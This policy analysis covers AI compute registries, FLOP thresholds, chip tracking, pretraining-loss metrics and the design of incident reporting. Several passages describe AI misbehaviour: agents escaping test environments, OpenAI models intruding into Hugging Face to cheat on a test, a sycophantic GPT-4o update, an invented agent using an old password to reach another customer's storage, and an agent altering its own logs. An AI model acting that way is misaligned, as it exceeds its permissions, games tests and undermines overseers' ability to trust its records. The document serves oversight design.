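A model register is complete only if developers file an entry for every model. A compute registry starts from the machines that train the models, because machines are harder to hide. A state could record training runs, the data centres that host them, or individual chips.

| Record | What it could reveal | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|
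| Training runs | Who trained a model, when, and with how much compute | Runs below the threshold, and runs that the developer doesn't declare |
| Data centres | Who owns a site, where it is, and its maximum capacity | Whether the machines are training a model, serving customers or forecasting the weather |
| Individual chips | Who owns each chip and where it should be | Who rents the chip, and for what |

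Suppose a developer rents 100,000 chips for a month from a cloud company, which leases its building from a landlord. The developer would appear in the first record, the landlord in the second and the cloud company in the third. If the developer declared only half the compute those chips could have delivered, an official with all three records would have reason to ask why, though the explanation might be innocent, such as idle chips.

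A chip registry would have to be nearly complete to rule out a secret training run. If a country held five million advanced chips and its registry missed 2% of them, somebody who could gather and connect the 100,000 unregistered chips would have enough for the run above. Chips already in use would be the hardest to register, as existing rifles were in Canada.

### Counting the operations

For a language model, a simple formula gives a good estimate:

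training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

For each training token, the model does about one multiplication and one addition per parameter to make its prediction. Working out how to adjust each parameter then takes about four more operations. Training a model with one trillion parameters on 20 trillion tokens therefore takes about 6 × 10<sup>12</sup> × (2 × 10<sup>13</sup>) = 1.2 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP.

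An inspector could check a developer's figure against its hardware:

training compute ≈ number of chips × effective speed × time

If 100,000 chips each perform an effective 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> operations a second for 30 days (2.59 million seconds), they perform about 1.04 × 10<sup>26</sup> in total. The effective rate is lower than the peak rate because chips spend much of their time waiting for data. If the peak is 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second, these chips run at 40% of it. At 38%, the same month would yield 9.8 × 10<sup>25</sup>, just under a threshold of 10<sup>26</sup>, so two engineers with slightly different estimates could disagree in good faith about whether the law covers the run.

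Many large models use only some of their parameters for each token, and the formula should count only those. If the trillion-parameter model uses 100 billion for each token, its training compute falls to a tenth of the first estimate.

| Training run or legal threshold | FLOP |
|---|---|
| One trillion parameters, 50 billion active, 20 trillion tokens | 6 × 10<sup>24</sup> |
| **EU threshold for presuming systemic risk** | 10<sup>25</sup> |
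| One trillion parameters, 100 billion active, 20 trillion tokens | 1.2 × 10<sup>25</sup> |
| **California's SB 53 and the 2023 US executive order** | 10<sup>26</sup> |
| 100,000 chips for 30 days | 1.04 × 10<sup>26</sup> |
| One trillion parameters, all active, 20 trillion tokens | 1.2 × 10<sup>26</sup> |

### The US reporting duty and its end

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 covered training runs and data centres. It relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president demand information from industry. Companies training, or planning to train, a model above a set compute threshold had to tell the government about the run, the security of the model's weights and the results of safety tests.

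Companies also had to report the location and capacity of any large computing cluster they acquired. A cluster counted if its machines were in a single data centre, had fast connections and could perform 10<sup>20</sup> operations a second at peak. Reaching that speed would take 100,000 of the chips in the example above. A company that divided 120,000 chips equally between two sites could have stayed below the reporting threshold.

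In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed making these reports quarterly. The rule would have required companies to declare the large training runs and cluster purchases they planned for the next six months, so officials would have known about a model before its training began. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, before the department had made the rule final. The reporting requirement had lasted less than fifteen months, too short to learn much about whether companies reported accurately or officials could use the reports.

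Another proposal, from January 2024, would have made US cloud companies verify the identity of their foreign customers and report any that trained large models that could help hackers. It would have covered foreign developers that rent chips, who would not appear in a record of chip owners. The proposal was also unfinished when Trump revoked Biden's order. But it relied partly on a separate 2021 order that he left in place, so the identity checks still had a legal basis.

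### Tracking exported chips

In Congress, the Chip Security Act aims more narrowly to stop people smuggling advanced chips to China. The original bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Chip Security Act* (2025), gave the Commerce Department 180 days after enactment to require location checks. Two months later, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025) offered several ways to meet the requirement. Auditors could visit the buyer's site, a US company that still controlled the chips could certify that it had them all, or the chips could answer signals from a trusted server.

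The signal method relies on the speed of light. If a chip's reply arrives 10 milliseconds after the server sends its request, the chip can't be more than 1,500 kilometres away. A smuggler can delay a reply to make a chip seem further away, but can't make it seem closer without copying the chip's secret key to another device. A slow reply could mean smuggling or a congested network. The method also doesn't reveal who is using the chip.

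The version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026 allows a year instead of 180 days. According to the text quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), it applies to chips that companies export or transfer within foreign countries, so it would not cover chips that stay in the United States. Rehman, a blogger with no legal background, also noticed that the bill calls for "periodic" audits but does not require surprise visits. An owner who knew the date could hide evidence before the auditors arrived.

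The chip industry's trade association called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March. But Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsored the bill, said representatives of the chipmaker Nvidia had told him privately that the company could do the tracking. The representatives never put this in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment.

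Even if tracking is feasible, it may not be safe. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* argues that location checks would give attackers a new way into the systems that use the chips. The risk depends on the design. Software that only answers a timing request is less dangerous than software that lets an outsider switch the chip off. An amendment drafted in June for the U.S. House of Representatives (2026) would have the government consult security experts and report to Congress within 210 days.

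The bill would also require chipmakers to report possible diversions to restricted buyers, according to *Pass the Chip Security Act*, a Washington Examiner editorial supporting the bill. These reports could be useful even if the location checks work poorly, since a salesperson may notice a suspicious order before any chips leave the warehouse.

By mid-October, the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version of the annual defence bill (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*). In November, the Chip Security Act was one of three chip bills that senators might add to the defence bill. Rehman expected the final text in December.

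### Why a threshold ages

A threshold in FLOP becomes outdated mainly because developers learn to do more with each operation. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* collects three estimates of this progress, from the research group Epoch AI, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei and a study of falling prices. They imply that the compute needed for a given performance halves every six to eight months. At these rates, a model that once took 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP to train would take less than 10<sup>25</sup> within 20 to 27 months, which would put it below both the EU's and California's thresholds.

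Some companies have moved much faster. The AI company Magic reports in *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* that it matched DeepSeek V4 Pro Base, a leading Chinese open-weight model, with about a fiftieth of the compute, or around half of what OpenAI used for GPT-3 in 2020. The formula gives 3.2 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP for GPT-3 (175 billion parameters and 300 billion training tokens), and half of that is about one-sixtieth of the EU threshold. Magic puts the cost at roughly $500,000. A threshold low enough to cover such a run would also cover many small laboratories.

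Better data may do more than better model designs to make training efficient. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models with each year's public methods and datasets. Between 2019 and 2025, improvements in data made training 12 times more efficient, and improvements in the models made it 3.7 times more efficient. Their largest runs used only 10<sup>19</sup> FLOP, a ten-millionth of California's threshold, so the result may not hold for large models. If it does, a registry that records only the amount of compute will miss the main reason that the same amount of compute produces better models over time.

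Developers also use compute after pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. They then use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and is rewarded for succeeding. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining results but scored 127 and 149 on a general index of capability, and he attributes much of the gain to reinforcement learning. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best scores on its index began rising almost twice as fast in April 2024, roughly when developers turned to reinforcement learning. SB 53 counts compute from these later stages of training, as would the registry that McKernon and colleagues propose. Neither counts the compute a finished model uses to think longer about a question.

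Distillation is harder to count. A developer trains a new model on a stronger model's answers, so the new one gains some of the stronger model's ability with much less compute. Training a new model with 50 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens takes 3 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, below both thresholds, even if the stronger model took 100 times as much. Legislators could require the developer to name the stronger model, but a developer that had used a rival's model without permission would have good reason to lie. Developers could also split a run into stages. Four stages of 3 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP add up to 1.2 × 10<sup>26</sup>, but a rule applied to each stage separately would miss the total. Legislators can deal with this by counting cumulative compute.

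### What OpenAI's loss figures show

One alternative is to measure what the training achieved. Pretraining loss, also called log-perplexity, measures how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains it with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The tester takes the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to "chocolate" after "I really like". The loss is the average of this value over all the words tested. A model that always gave the right word a 50% chance would have a loss of 0.69.

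In November 2026, OpenAI published the pretraining loss for 13 of its models, tested on its own code. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for METR, Cotra and Denain (2026) calculated that the loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times faster. This means that the typical probability a model gave to the correct next token had been growing by about 2% a year and was now growing by 17% a year.

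This is strong evidence that OpenAI's pretraining began improving much faster, but it doesn't show how much compute each model used. Raschka would like to see the same chart with FLOP on the horizontal axis. That would matter a great deal for a registry, because a FLOP threshold would have caught the change if OpenAI simply used far more compute, but would have missed part of it if OpenAI found better methods.

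The LessWrong user gw argues in *gw's Shortform* (2026) that OpenAI was catching up after failing to scale up pretraining for two years, and that it applied two years of research and its spare computing power at once. This is plausible, and if true, the steep slope may not last. According to Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), the philosopher Toby Ord worried that the shape of the curve came from how OpenAI measured it. The blogger doubts this but notes that OpenAI tested the models on a small amount of text.

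In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), proposes that developers use loss as a shared measure and agree on limits based partly on it. A METR employee, speaking personally, thought this much better than using compute alone, because much of the recent progress has come from efficiency. But *Perplexity and Intelligence* also points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, had similar losses. A registry of losses would therefore have shown little change over a period when OpenAI's models improved greatly through later training. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), published his company's loss curve too, but warned that loss has drawbacks as the basis for a limit.

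Developers could also manipulate the loss figure. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, point out that a model could be extremely capable without ever using the letter Z. If one token in 1,000 contains a Z, and the developer makes the model assign each of those tokens a one-in-a-billion probability, the average loss rises by about 0.02, enough to hide nearly a year of progress at OpenAI's earlier pace. Loss would still be worth recording alongside FLOP, because a developer would then have to falsify two figures consistently.

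### What outsiders can already see

A government may not need a registry to find the largest data centres. Epoch AI already estimates their capacity, and such sites are hard to conceal because they need power lines and building permits, and satellites can photograph their cooling equipment. If analysts estimate that a site draws 150 megawatts and that each chip needs 1.5 kilowatts, including cooling, they can calculate that it holds about 100,000 chips. If the true figure per chip is between 1.2 and 1.8 kilowatts, the site holds between 83,000 and 125,000 chips, which is accurate enough for most planning.

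Analysts can't tell from a photograph of a data center whether its chips spent the month training one model with 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, training ten smaller ones or answering customers' questions. Only the developer and the cloud company know, and a law could require them to disclose it and penalize false answers. The law could also cover chips in ordinary-looking buildings that analysts overlook. The argument for a legal duty to report is therefore stronger for training runs than for the largest sites.

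A central list of sites would help saboteurs and people trying to steal model weights. This is a fairly weak objection to listing the largest sites, because anyone can already find them. It is a much stronger objection to also recording which developer's weights are at each site and how the owner guards them.

Governments keep similar registries when they consider a danger serious enough. McKernon and colleagues describe the US Federal Select Agent Program, which keeps a national database of organisations that handle dangerous pathogens and toxins. Each organisation must disclose which substances it will handle, who has access to them and how it keeps them secure, and inspectors check the answers. If a pathogen escaped, officials would know which laboratories to call. If an AI agent were running on rented chips outside its developer's control, they would need to know which data centres to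 call.

A compute registry could serve this purpose without holding every detail. Owners could keep the full list of chip serial numbers on their own premises and file only the site's contact details, the number of chips and a cryptographic fingerprint, a short code calculated from the list. An inspector could recalculate the code during a visit to check whether anyone had altered the list since the owner filed the code. A thief who copied the registry would still learn where the chips were, but not which chips each site held or how the owner protected them.

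## What the cases share, where AI differs and what designs follow

The nineteen main systems differ widely in size, purpose and outcome.

| System | Purpose | Design | Reporters and users | Main weakness | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ContactPoint, England | Show who else works with a child | Pointer index | 390,000 users expected, 800 trained | Local data arrived late | Abandoned 2010 |
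| Integrated Children's System, England and Wales | Standardise social work files | Case record | Council social workers | Forms too long to complete | Cut back 2009 |
| Vetting and Barring Scheme register | Check adults who work with children or vulnerable adults | Register | 11.3 million registrants expected | Coverage kept growing | Abandoned 2010, before opening |
| Barred lists | Keep dangerous adults out of such work | Register | Employers | Some roles fall outside | In use |
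| Long-gun registry, Canada | Trace guns and owners | Register | 1.9 million owners; police | High cost, unchecked records | Abandoned 2012 |
| Firearms registry, New Zealand | Trace guns and owners | Register | 63% of licence holders by June 2026 | About a third of entries needed correcting or updating | Filling up until 2028 |
| ViSOR, Britain | Manage sexual and violent offenders | Case record | Police, prisons; about 2,000 cleared probation staff | Slow vetting, double entry | Underused by probation |
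| Youth reference index, Netherlands | Connect professionals worried about the same child | Pointer index | Youth professionals, by choice | A match needs two flags | Underused; bill would end the duty |
| CP-IS hospital alerts, England | Link hospitals and social workers | Pointer index with a few facts | All councils; over 1,200 urgent care sites | Effect on children unknown | Growing since 2014 |
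| Aviation Safety Reporting System, US | Learn from pilots' mistakes | Incident reports | Over 10,000 reports a month | Cannot give accident rates | Running since 1976 |
| National Reporting and Learning System, England | Learn from harm to patients | Incident reports | About 2 million reports a year | Too many routine reports | Replaced |
| AI Incident Database | Record AI harms | Incident reports from news | 123 named contributors | Depends on press attention | Growing |
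| OECD monitor | Record AI harms | Automated news search | Software; policymakers | Duplicate events | Running |
| US crash order | Find faults in automated driving | Mandatory incident reports | 108 companies | No mileage figures | Cut back 2025 |
| California's SB 53 | Alert the state to catastrophic risks | Mandatory incident reports | A few frontier developers | Definition leaves out most near misses | In force; expansion proposed |
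| Generative AI lists, China | Control public AI services | Model register | 2,200 entries | Security assessments stay secret | Growing |
| High-risk database, EU | Oversee AI in sensitive uses | Model register | Providers; public authorities | Main duties not yet in force | Postponed to 2027–28 |
| Algorithm register, Netherlands | Show what AI the state uses | Model register | 70 central bodies audited | Held 5% of the systems auditors found | Incomplete |
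| Compute reports, US | Alert the state to large training runs | Compute registry | Developers; owners of large clusters | Rested on an executive order | Abandoned 2025 |

### Which explanations hold up

A narrow remit isn't enough to make people use a system, even though the successful hospital alerts, barred lists and pilots' reports each do one limited job. The Dutch index recorded little more than who was worried about whom, and many professionals still didn't use it. ViSOR covers a small and plainly dangerous group, yet most probation officers never open it. A wide remit also doesn't always make a system fail. New Zealand aims to register every lawfully held gun and has passed 700,000.

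Slightly better evidence suggests that a narrow remit helps a system survive politically. In 2010 the same British ministers dropped the register of 11 million adults but kept the barred lists. Two years later Canada's Parliament ended registration for long guns but kept it for handguns. But in both cases politicians kept the part that dealt with the more obvious danger, so its smaller size may not be why it survived.

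High costs and bad data explain these failures less well. Canada had already spent most of the money when it repealed its registry. Its police had searched gun records despite the errors in them, and NASA has run a respected system for fifty years without verifying the reports. Bad data limit what people can safely do with a system, but no government closed one of these systems mainly for that reason. Access rules have also caused trouble. ContactPoint's critics objected to its hundreds of thousands of planned users, while ViSOR gave too few people access.

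Trust matters most when nobody could otherwise learn of an event. NASA can't punish pilots, so they tell it about lapses that no radar detected. Carmakers report crashes to a regulator that can punish them, because hiding a crash is risky. It leaves a wrecked car and often an injured witness.

The best explanation of these cases is that people keep a record properly when it soon helps them or when they can't proceed without it. Some of the evidence comes from comparisons within a single system. Police keep better ViSOR records than probation officers, who get less use from them, though the police also had easier access. Social workers rated ICS most highly for storing the practical details they needed. Chinese companies file because they can't launch a chatbot otherwise. The AI Incident Database is an exception, since its volunteers get almost nothing in return. Enthusiasts can evidently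 sustain a small system, but a state can't count on finding enough of them.

Politics explains most of the closures. All four abandoned systems ended within about a year of an election that gave their opponents the power to end them, so abandonment is poor evidence that a database didn't work.

These nineteen systems are also a biased sample, because many attracted attention by failing or by lasting. Auditors write about large, expensive failures, but few people write about a small database that quietly closes. Suppose a country has 100 large databases and 400 small ones, and 30% of each kind fail. If auditors examine 80% of the large failures and 5% of the small ones, they will describe 24 large failures and 6 small ones. Their readers will conclude that large databases are more likely to fail, although both kinds fail at the same rate.

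The successes are too few to correct the bias. If half of all databases are narrow and scope has no effect on survival, three survivors picked at random will all be narrow one time in eight. Anyone looking for a contrast with ContactPoint will also tend to pick narrow survivors.

Incident counts can't give a rate without exposure data, and an index that needs two voluntary flags will miss most cases if few people flag. Both claims are arithmetic, so they don't depend on the sample. The claim about prompt usefulness is well supported, though not proven. It is also safe to say that vetting without enough staff to process applications keeps out the people a system needs. The evidence doesn't support a general rule that big central databases fail. It also doesn't show that the surviving databases protect anyone, because nobody has properly measured the effect of either CP-IS or ContactPoint on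 children.

### Where AI makes the job easier or harder

A wrong entry in ContactPoint could have helped a violent father find a child. A model register describes companies and their products, so most mistakes in it are less dangerous, and companies have a weaker claim to privacy than families do. This makes a register easier to run. These advantages are smaller for incident reports, because the logs behind them can contain users' private conversations. AI companies also usually report on themselves, as developers do under SB 53, whereas a teacher who raises a concern is reporting on somebody else's family. This makes honest data harder to get, and it makes pilots and gun owners, who also supply information about themselves, better precedents than social workers.

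Routine work is much easier with only a few frontier developers, because an official could phone all of them in an afternoon and easily tell them apart. But the small number also makes anonymity nearly impossible. If five companies run a certain kind of agent, a rival has a one-in-five chance of guessing who filed an anonymous report before reading any details. And if one company doesn't report, a large part of the data may be missing.

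Developers also hold much of the technical expertise, which makes the operator's job harder. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made its GPT-4o model excessively flattering. According to Ezell and colleagues, the company concluded that several training changes that had each looked beneficial alone may have caused the problem in combination. A state analyst with a short incident report and no training records would have had little chance of working this out. Developers' own preparations vary too. Sidhu and colleagues reviewed the published safety policies of 11 developers and found that only about half described a dedicated process for responding to incidents, though some developers may do more than they publish.

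The operator must also hire from a small pool of experts, many of whom work for the companies it oversees. The Carnegie Endowment's 2026 report on implementing SB 53, by Ziosi and a group led by Scott Singer, lists one contributor who has since joined Anthropic, another who now works at the California office that receives the incident reports, and an adviser who has joined OpenAI. Such moves can spread useful knowledge, but they make the operator's independence harder to guarantee.

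Developers have strong reasons to stay silent, which makes a database harder to run, though more so for some kinds of information than others. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI have agreed to tell one another about vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities through an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum. The Future of Life Institute (2025) found it unclear how they had put the agreement into practice. The agreement at least suggests that companies see some value in warning one another about shared dangers, which is also where Bommasani and colleagues expect reporting to work best. Staff could reveal what companies don't, but Winshell (2025) reports in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments to SB 53 narrowed the group it protects.

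The speed of change in AI mostly makes incident reporting and registration harder. Abraham and colleagues found a mean delay of 170 days between event and report for self-driving incidents drawn from the news, long enough for a developer to have replaced the software. Incident categories also go out of date. Sidhu and colleagues point out that a scheme based on the technology of a decade ago would now put most incidents under "other". Registers do benefit in one way, because developers retire models quickly. A register that listed only new releases would soon cover most commercial models in use, whereas Canada had to find rifles that had been in cupboards for decades. Such a register would still miss old models whose weights people had already downloaded.

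### What three reports recommend

The 2025 California report by Bommasani and colleagues recommends compulsory reporting for developers and voluntary reporting for users. Reporting would start with a narrow set of harms, and agencies would review the incident reports regularly and have the authority to widen the criteria. Officials would pass reports to agencies with relevant expertise, such as a health regulator, which could often act under existing law. The California report also warns that compulsion isn't enough, citing low compliance with mandatory reporting of vaccine reactions, and suggests legal protection as an incentive.

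*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, a 2026 paper by Sidhu and colleagues, focuses on how incident reports should be designed. A developer would file an initial report, follow-ups and a final report, all linked by the same number. The initial report would ask only for what a developer can reasonably know early on, and reporters would mark facts such as dates as known, estimated or unknown. This would suit engineers who are still investigating, and analysts could see which entries are guesses, but someone would have to chase developers for the follow-ups.

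Ziosi and the Carnegie group support California's approach of letting companies design their own safety practices while the state checks their claims. They want the state to receive enough information about serious incidents, and they call for stronger independent testing and for preparation for AI that automates AI research.

The clearest disagreement is about testing. Bommasani and colleagues suggest that developers could earn an exemption from mandatory reporting by testing a model sufficiently before release and publishing a summary. Sidhu and colleagues assume that real use produces failures that pre-release tests can't anticipate. They are right about this, because if tests caught everything, there would be little need for incident reports. Thorough testing might justify a shorter reporting form, but not an exemption.

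They also differ on scope. The California report starts narrow, while Sidhu and colleagues leave the boundary open. They point out that AI, unlike other dangerous industries, has no widely used system for monitoring near misses. However, their own monitoring guidelines begin when a model is deployed, so they would not cover agents that escape during internal tests.

Eight days after Carnegie published its report, California's governor proposed that the state, "not companies themselves", should set baseline standards. The Carnegie report doesn't present SB 53 as the last word, so the two positions are compatible in principle, but the governor would leave companies less discretion. Where the California and Carnegie reports agree, their views aren't independent, because Singer was a lead writer of both and they share several other contributors.

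### What to file, and with whom

Wei and Heim identify seven questions that the designer of an incident system must settle, including its policy goal, who receives reports and whether reporters stay anonymous. The designer should settle the goal first. For near misses, the most useful goal is to stop other companies from repeating the mistake, which favours a system closer to NASA's than to one built for prosecution.

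A short report is better than a full case record, provided the developer keeps the evidence. Ezell and colleagues separate what belongs in a report from what developers should keep for investigators, such as activity logs and details of the tools an agent used. The report then works like an entry in a pointer index. However, this leaves a company under suspicion holding the evidence against itself. *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws* (LaRoche, 2026) finds that state laws require reports but don't specify what evidence developers must keep or what investigation should follow. A law could require developers to keep the logs for two years and file a cryptographic fingerprint of them with the first notice. The fingerprint would reveal later changes to the logs, but not entries that were false from the start.

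Near misses should therefore go to an independent incident desk that can't fine anyone, and actual harm to the regulator. Information could get stuck between the two bodies, as it did between police and probation, so the desk would have to pass on any continuing danger to life at once, and tell companies in advance that it will. The desk also couldn't make a company fix a fault, so it would need to refer repeated failures to the regulator.

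The state should protect prompt reports of near misses and punish concealment heavily. Officials could not use a protected report itself to impose a fine, but they could investigate the same event from other evidence, as the US aviation regulator can with radar. A careless company might report every embarrassment to gain protection, so the law should exclude deliberate violations, actual harm to outsiders and faults that the company has reported before but failed to fix. Protecting contractors as well as employees who speak up would make concealment riskier, though developers would have to pay for extra reporting channels.

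A lower tier for near misses is worth having because officials will learn too little from the few serious harms. A developer would file a notice if an agent got past a security control, if harm was avoided only because of something outside the AI system, or if an event contradicted a claim in the developer's own safety documents. The danger is that officials will receive more notices than they can review. Suppose ten developers each file 200 notices a year. If an analyst spends 15 minutes on each and another 40 hours on each of the most serious 5%, the reviews take 4,500 hours, a year's work for about three people. If each developer instead forwards 20,000 automated alerts, spending 15 minutes on each would take 50,000 hours, a year's work for about 31 people. The rule should require a person at the company to check an alert before filing it, even though some people will use that check to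 discard awkward cases.

The first estimate may even be too high at present. The Governor of California refers to dozens of recent incidents in which models escaped test environments and exploited weaknesses on outside platforms. At that rate, one analyst could read every report, though nobody knows how many lesser events companies have not disclosed.

### Keeping the system useful and limited

Access should depend on a person's job. The desk's analysts would see every report, a health agency would see those about medical products, and other developers would receive warnings without names. This reduces leaks but may hide a pattern that crosses fields, such as the same fault in a hospital and a bank. The analysts should look for such patterns, since they see every report. If staff need vetting, the law should set a deadline for it and the budget should cover it.

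The law should also limit the database to listed purposes, such as preventing repeated failures and tracing affected products. This makes scope creep harder, but it could block a sensible use that nobody foresaw, such as finding copies of a stolen model. Agencies could change which events qualify, as Bommasani and colleagues recommend, while adding a purpose would require a vote in the legislature. After a disaster, the legislature might approve a new purpose in a day, so this requirement would slow scope creep only in calmer times.

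None of this works without money for analysts. IFP, a US think tank, wants Congress to give the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal body that tests AI models, at least $84 million a year. If an analyst costs $250,000 a year, the three in the first estimate would cost $750,000, less than 1% of that budget. A sceptic might prefer to spend the money on testing, which can find faults before anyone gets hurt. That is a strong argument against a huge reporting system, but three analysts would take little money away from testing.

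Developers and the companies that host their models should publish figures on use. Bommasani and colleagues suggest periodic reports from hosting companies, which could also count downloads of models whose developers can't track them. In the 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index, companies scored only 15% on average for openness about the effects of their models. They may object that usage figures reveal their sales, but rounding the figures would partly protect them. Choosing a unit is harder. One request may start an agent that works all night, so hours of activity would often be more informative than the number of users.

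Finally, the reporting duty should expire after five years unless legislators renew it after considering an independent evaluation. ContactPoint's closure shows why the evaluation should come before the political decision. The best objection is that an expiry date lets opponents end a useful system by doing nothing, and companies might delay spending in the hope that the duty will lapse. A one-year automatic extension would reduce the risk of an accidental lapse. If the duty ends, officials should seal the records for a time rather than destroy them at once as Canada did.

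### One near miss, from the first alert to the annual report

Larch, an invented developer, is testing an agent that repairs software. The agent needs a file it isn't allowed to open. It finds an old password for a cloud company and tries to use it to enter another customer's storage. The password expired last week, so the attempt fails. The case resembles the Hugging Face intrusion but is milder. OpenAI's models carried out that intrusion to cheat on a test, according to CNAS's *Washington Can’t Afford to Ignore AI’s Warning Shot* (2026). SB 53 probably wouldn't require Larch to report the attempt.

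| When | Who acts | What they do | Who sees it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within a day | Larch's duty engineer | Warns the cloud company; files a one-page notice with the model version, the date, what the agent did, what stopped it and a fingerprint of the logs | Incident desk |
| Within a day | Desk analyst | Rings the engineer and looks up the model family in the model register | Incident desk; the regulator too if lives are in danger |
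| Within a fortnight | Larch | Files suspected causes and a planned fix, and opens its logs to the analyst | Incident desk |
| Within a fortnight | Desk analyst | Warns other developers that agents may search for old passwords | Frontier developers, without Larch's name |
| Within a year | Desk analyst | Checks that the fix works in Larch's latest version; publishes near misses by type, with hours of agent use | Public, in totals only |
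| Within a year | Independent auditor | Asks a sample of developers whether the warnings changed anything | Legislature |

The model register helps in a small way by showing the analyst that two other companies sell products built on an earlier version of the same model. She calls both that afternoon. According to the Governor of California, the state recently passed a law to create a registry of auditors, which will also set standards for their independence. California could find auditors through that registry.

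The system is most likely to fail before anyone files a report. Suppose Larch's monitoring catches 60% of such events, its staff recognise 80% of those as near misses, and they report 90% of the ones they recognise. Only 43% of the events would then reach the desk. If the cloud company could also file, and independently reported 30% of the events, the share would rise to 60%. This is a good reason to accept voluntary reports from outsiders, even though some will be mistaken.

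Larch's manager might also decide that a failed login with an expired password is an ordinary security matter. The agent might have altered its own logs before Larch calculated the fingerprint. Even a truthful report may name the wrong cause, and Larch would then fix something harmless while the fault remained. Other developers could ignore the warning, because the desk can't order them to act on it.

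The promise of protection would be hardest to keep if a later version of the agent caused a disaster. Legislators would ask who had been warned, and prosecutors would want the old near-miss report. If the state broke its promise by handing the report over, the prosecutors might win their case, but other developers would have good reason to stop filing.
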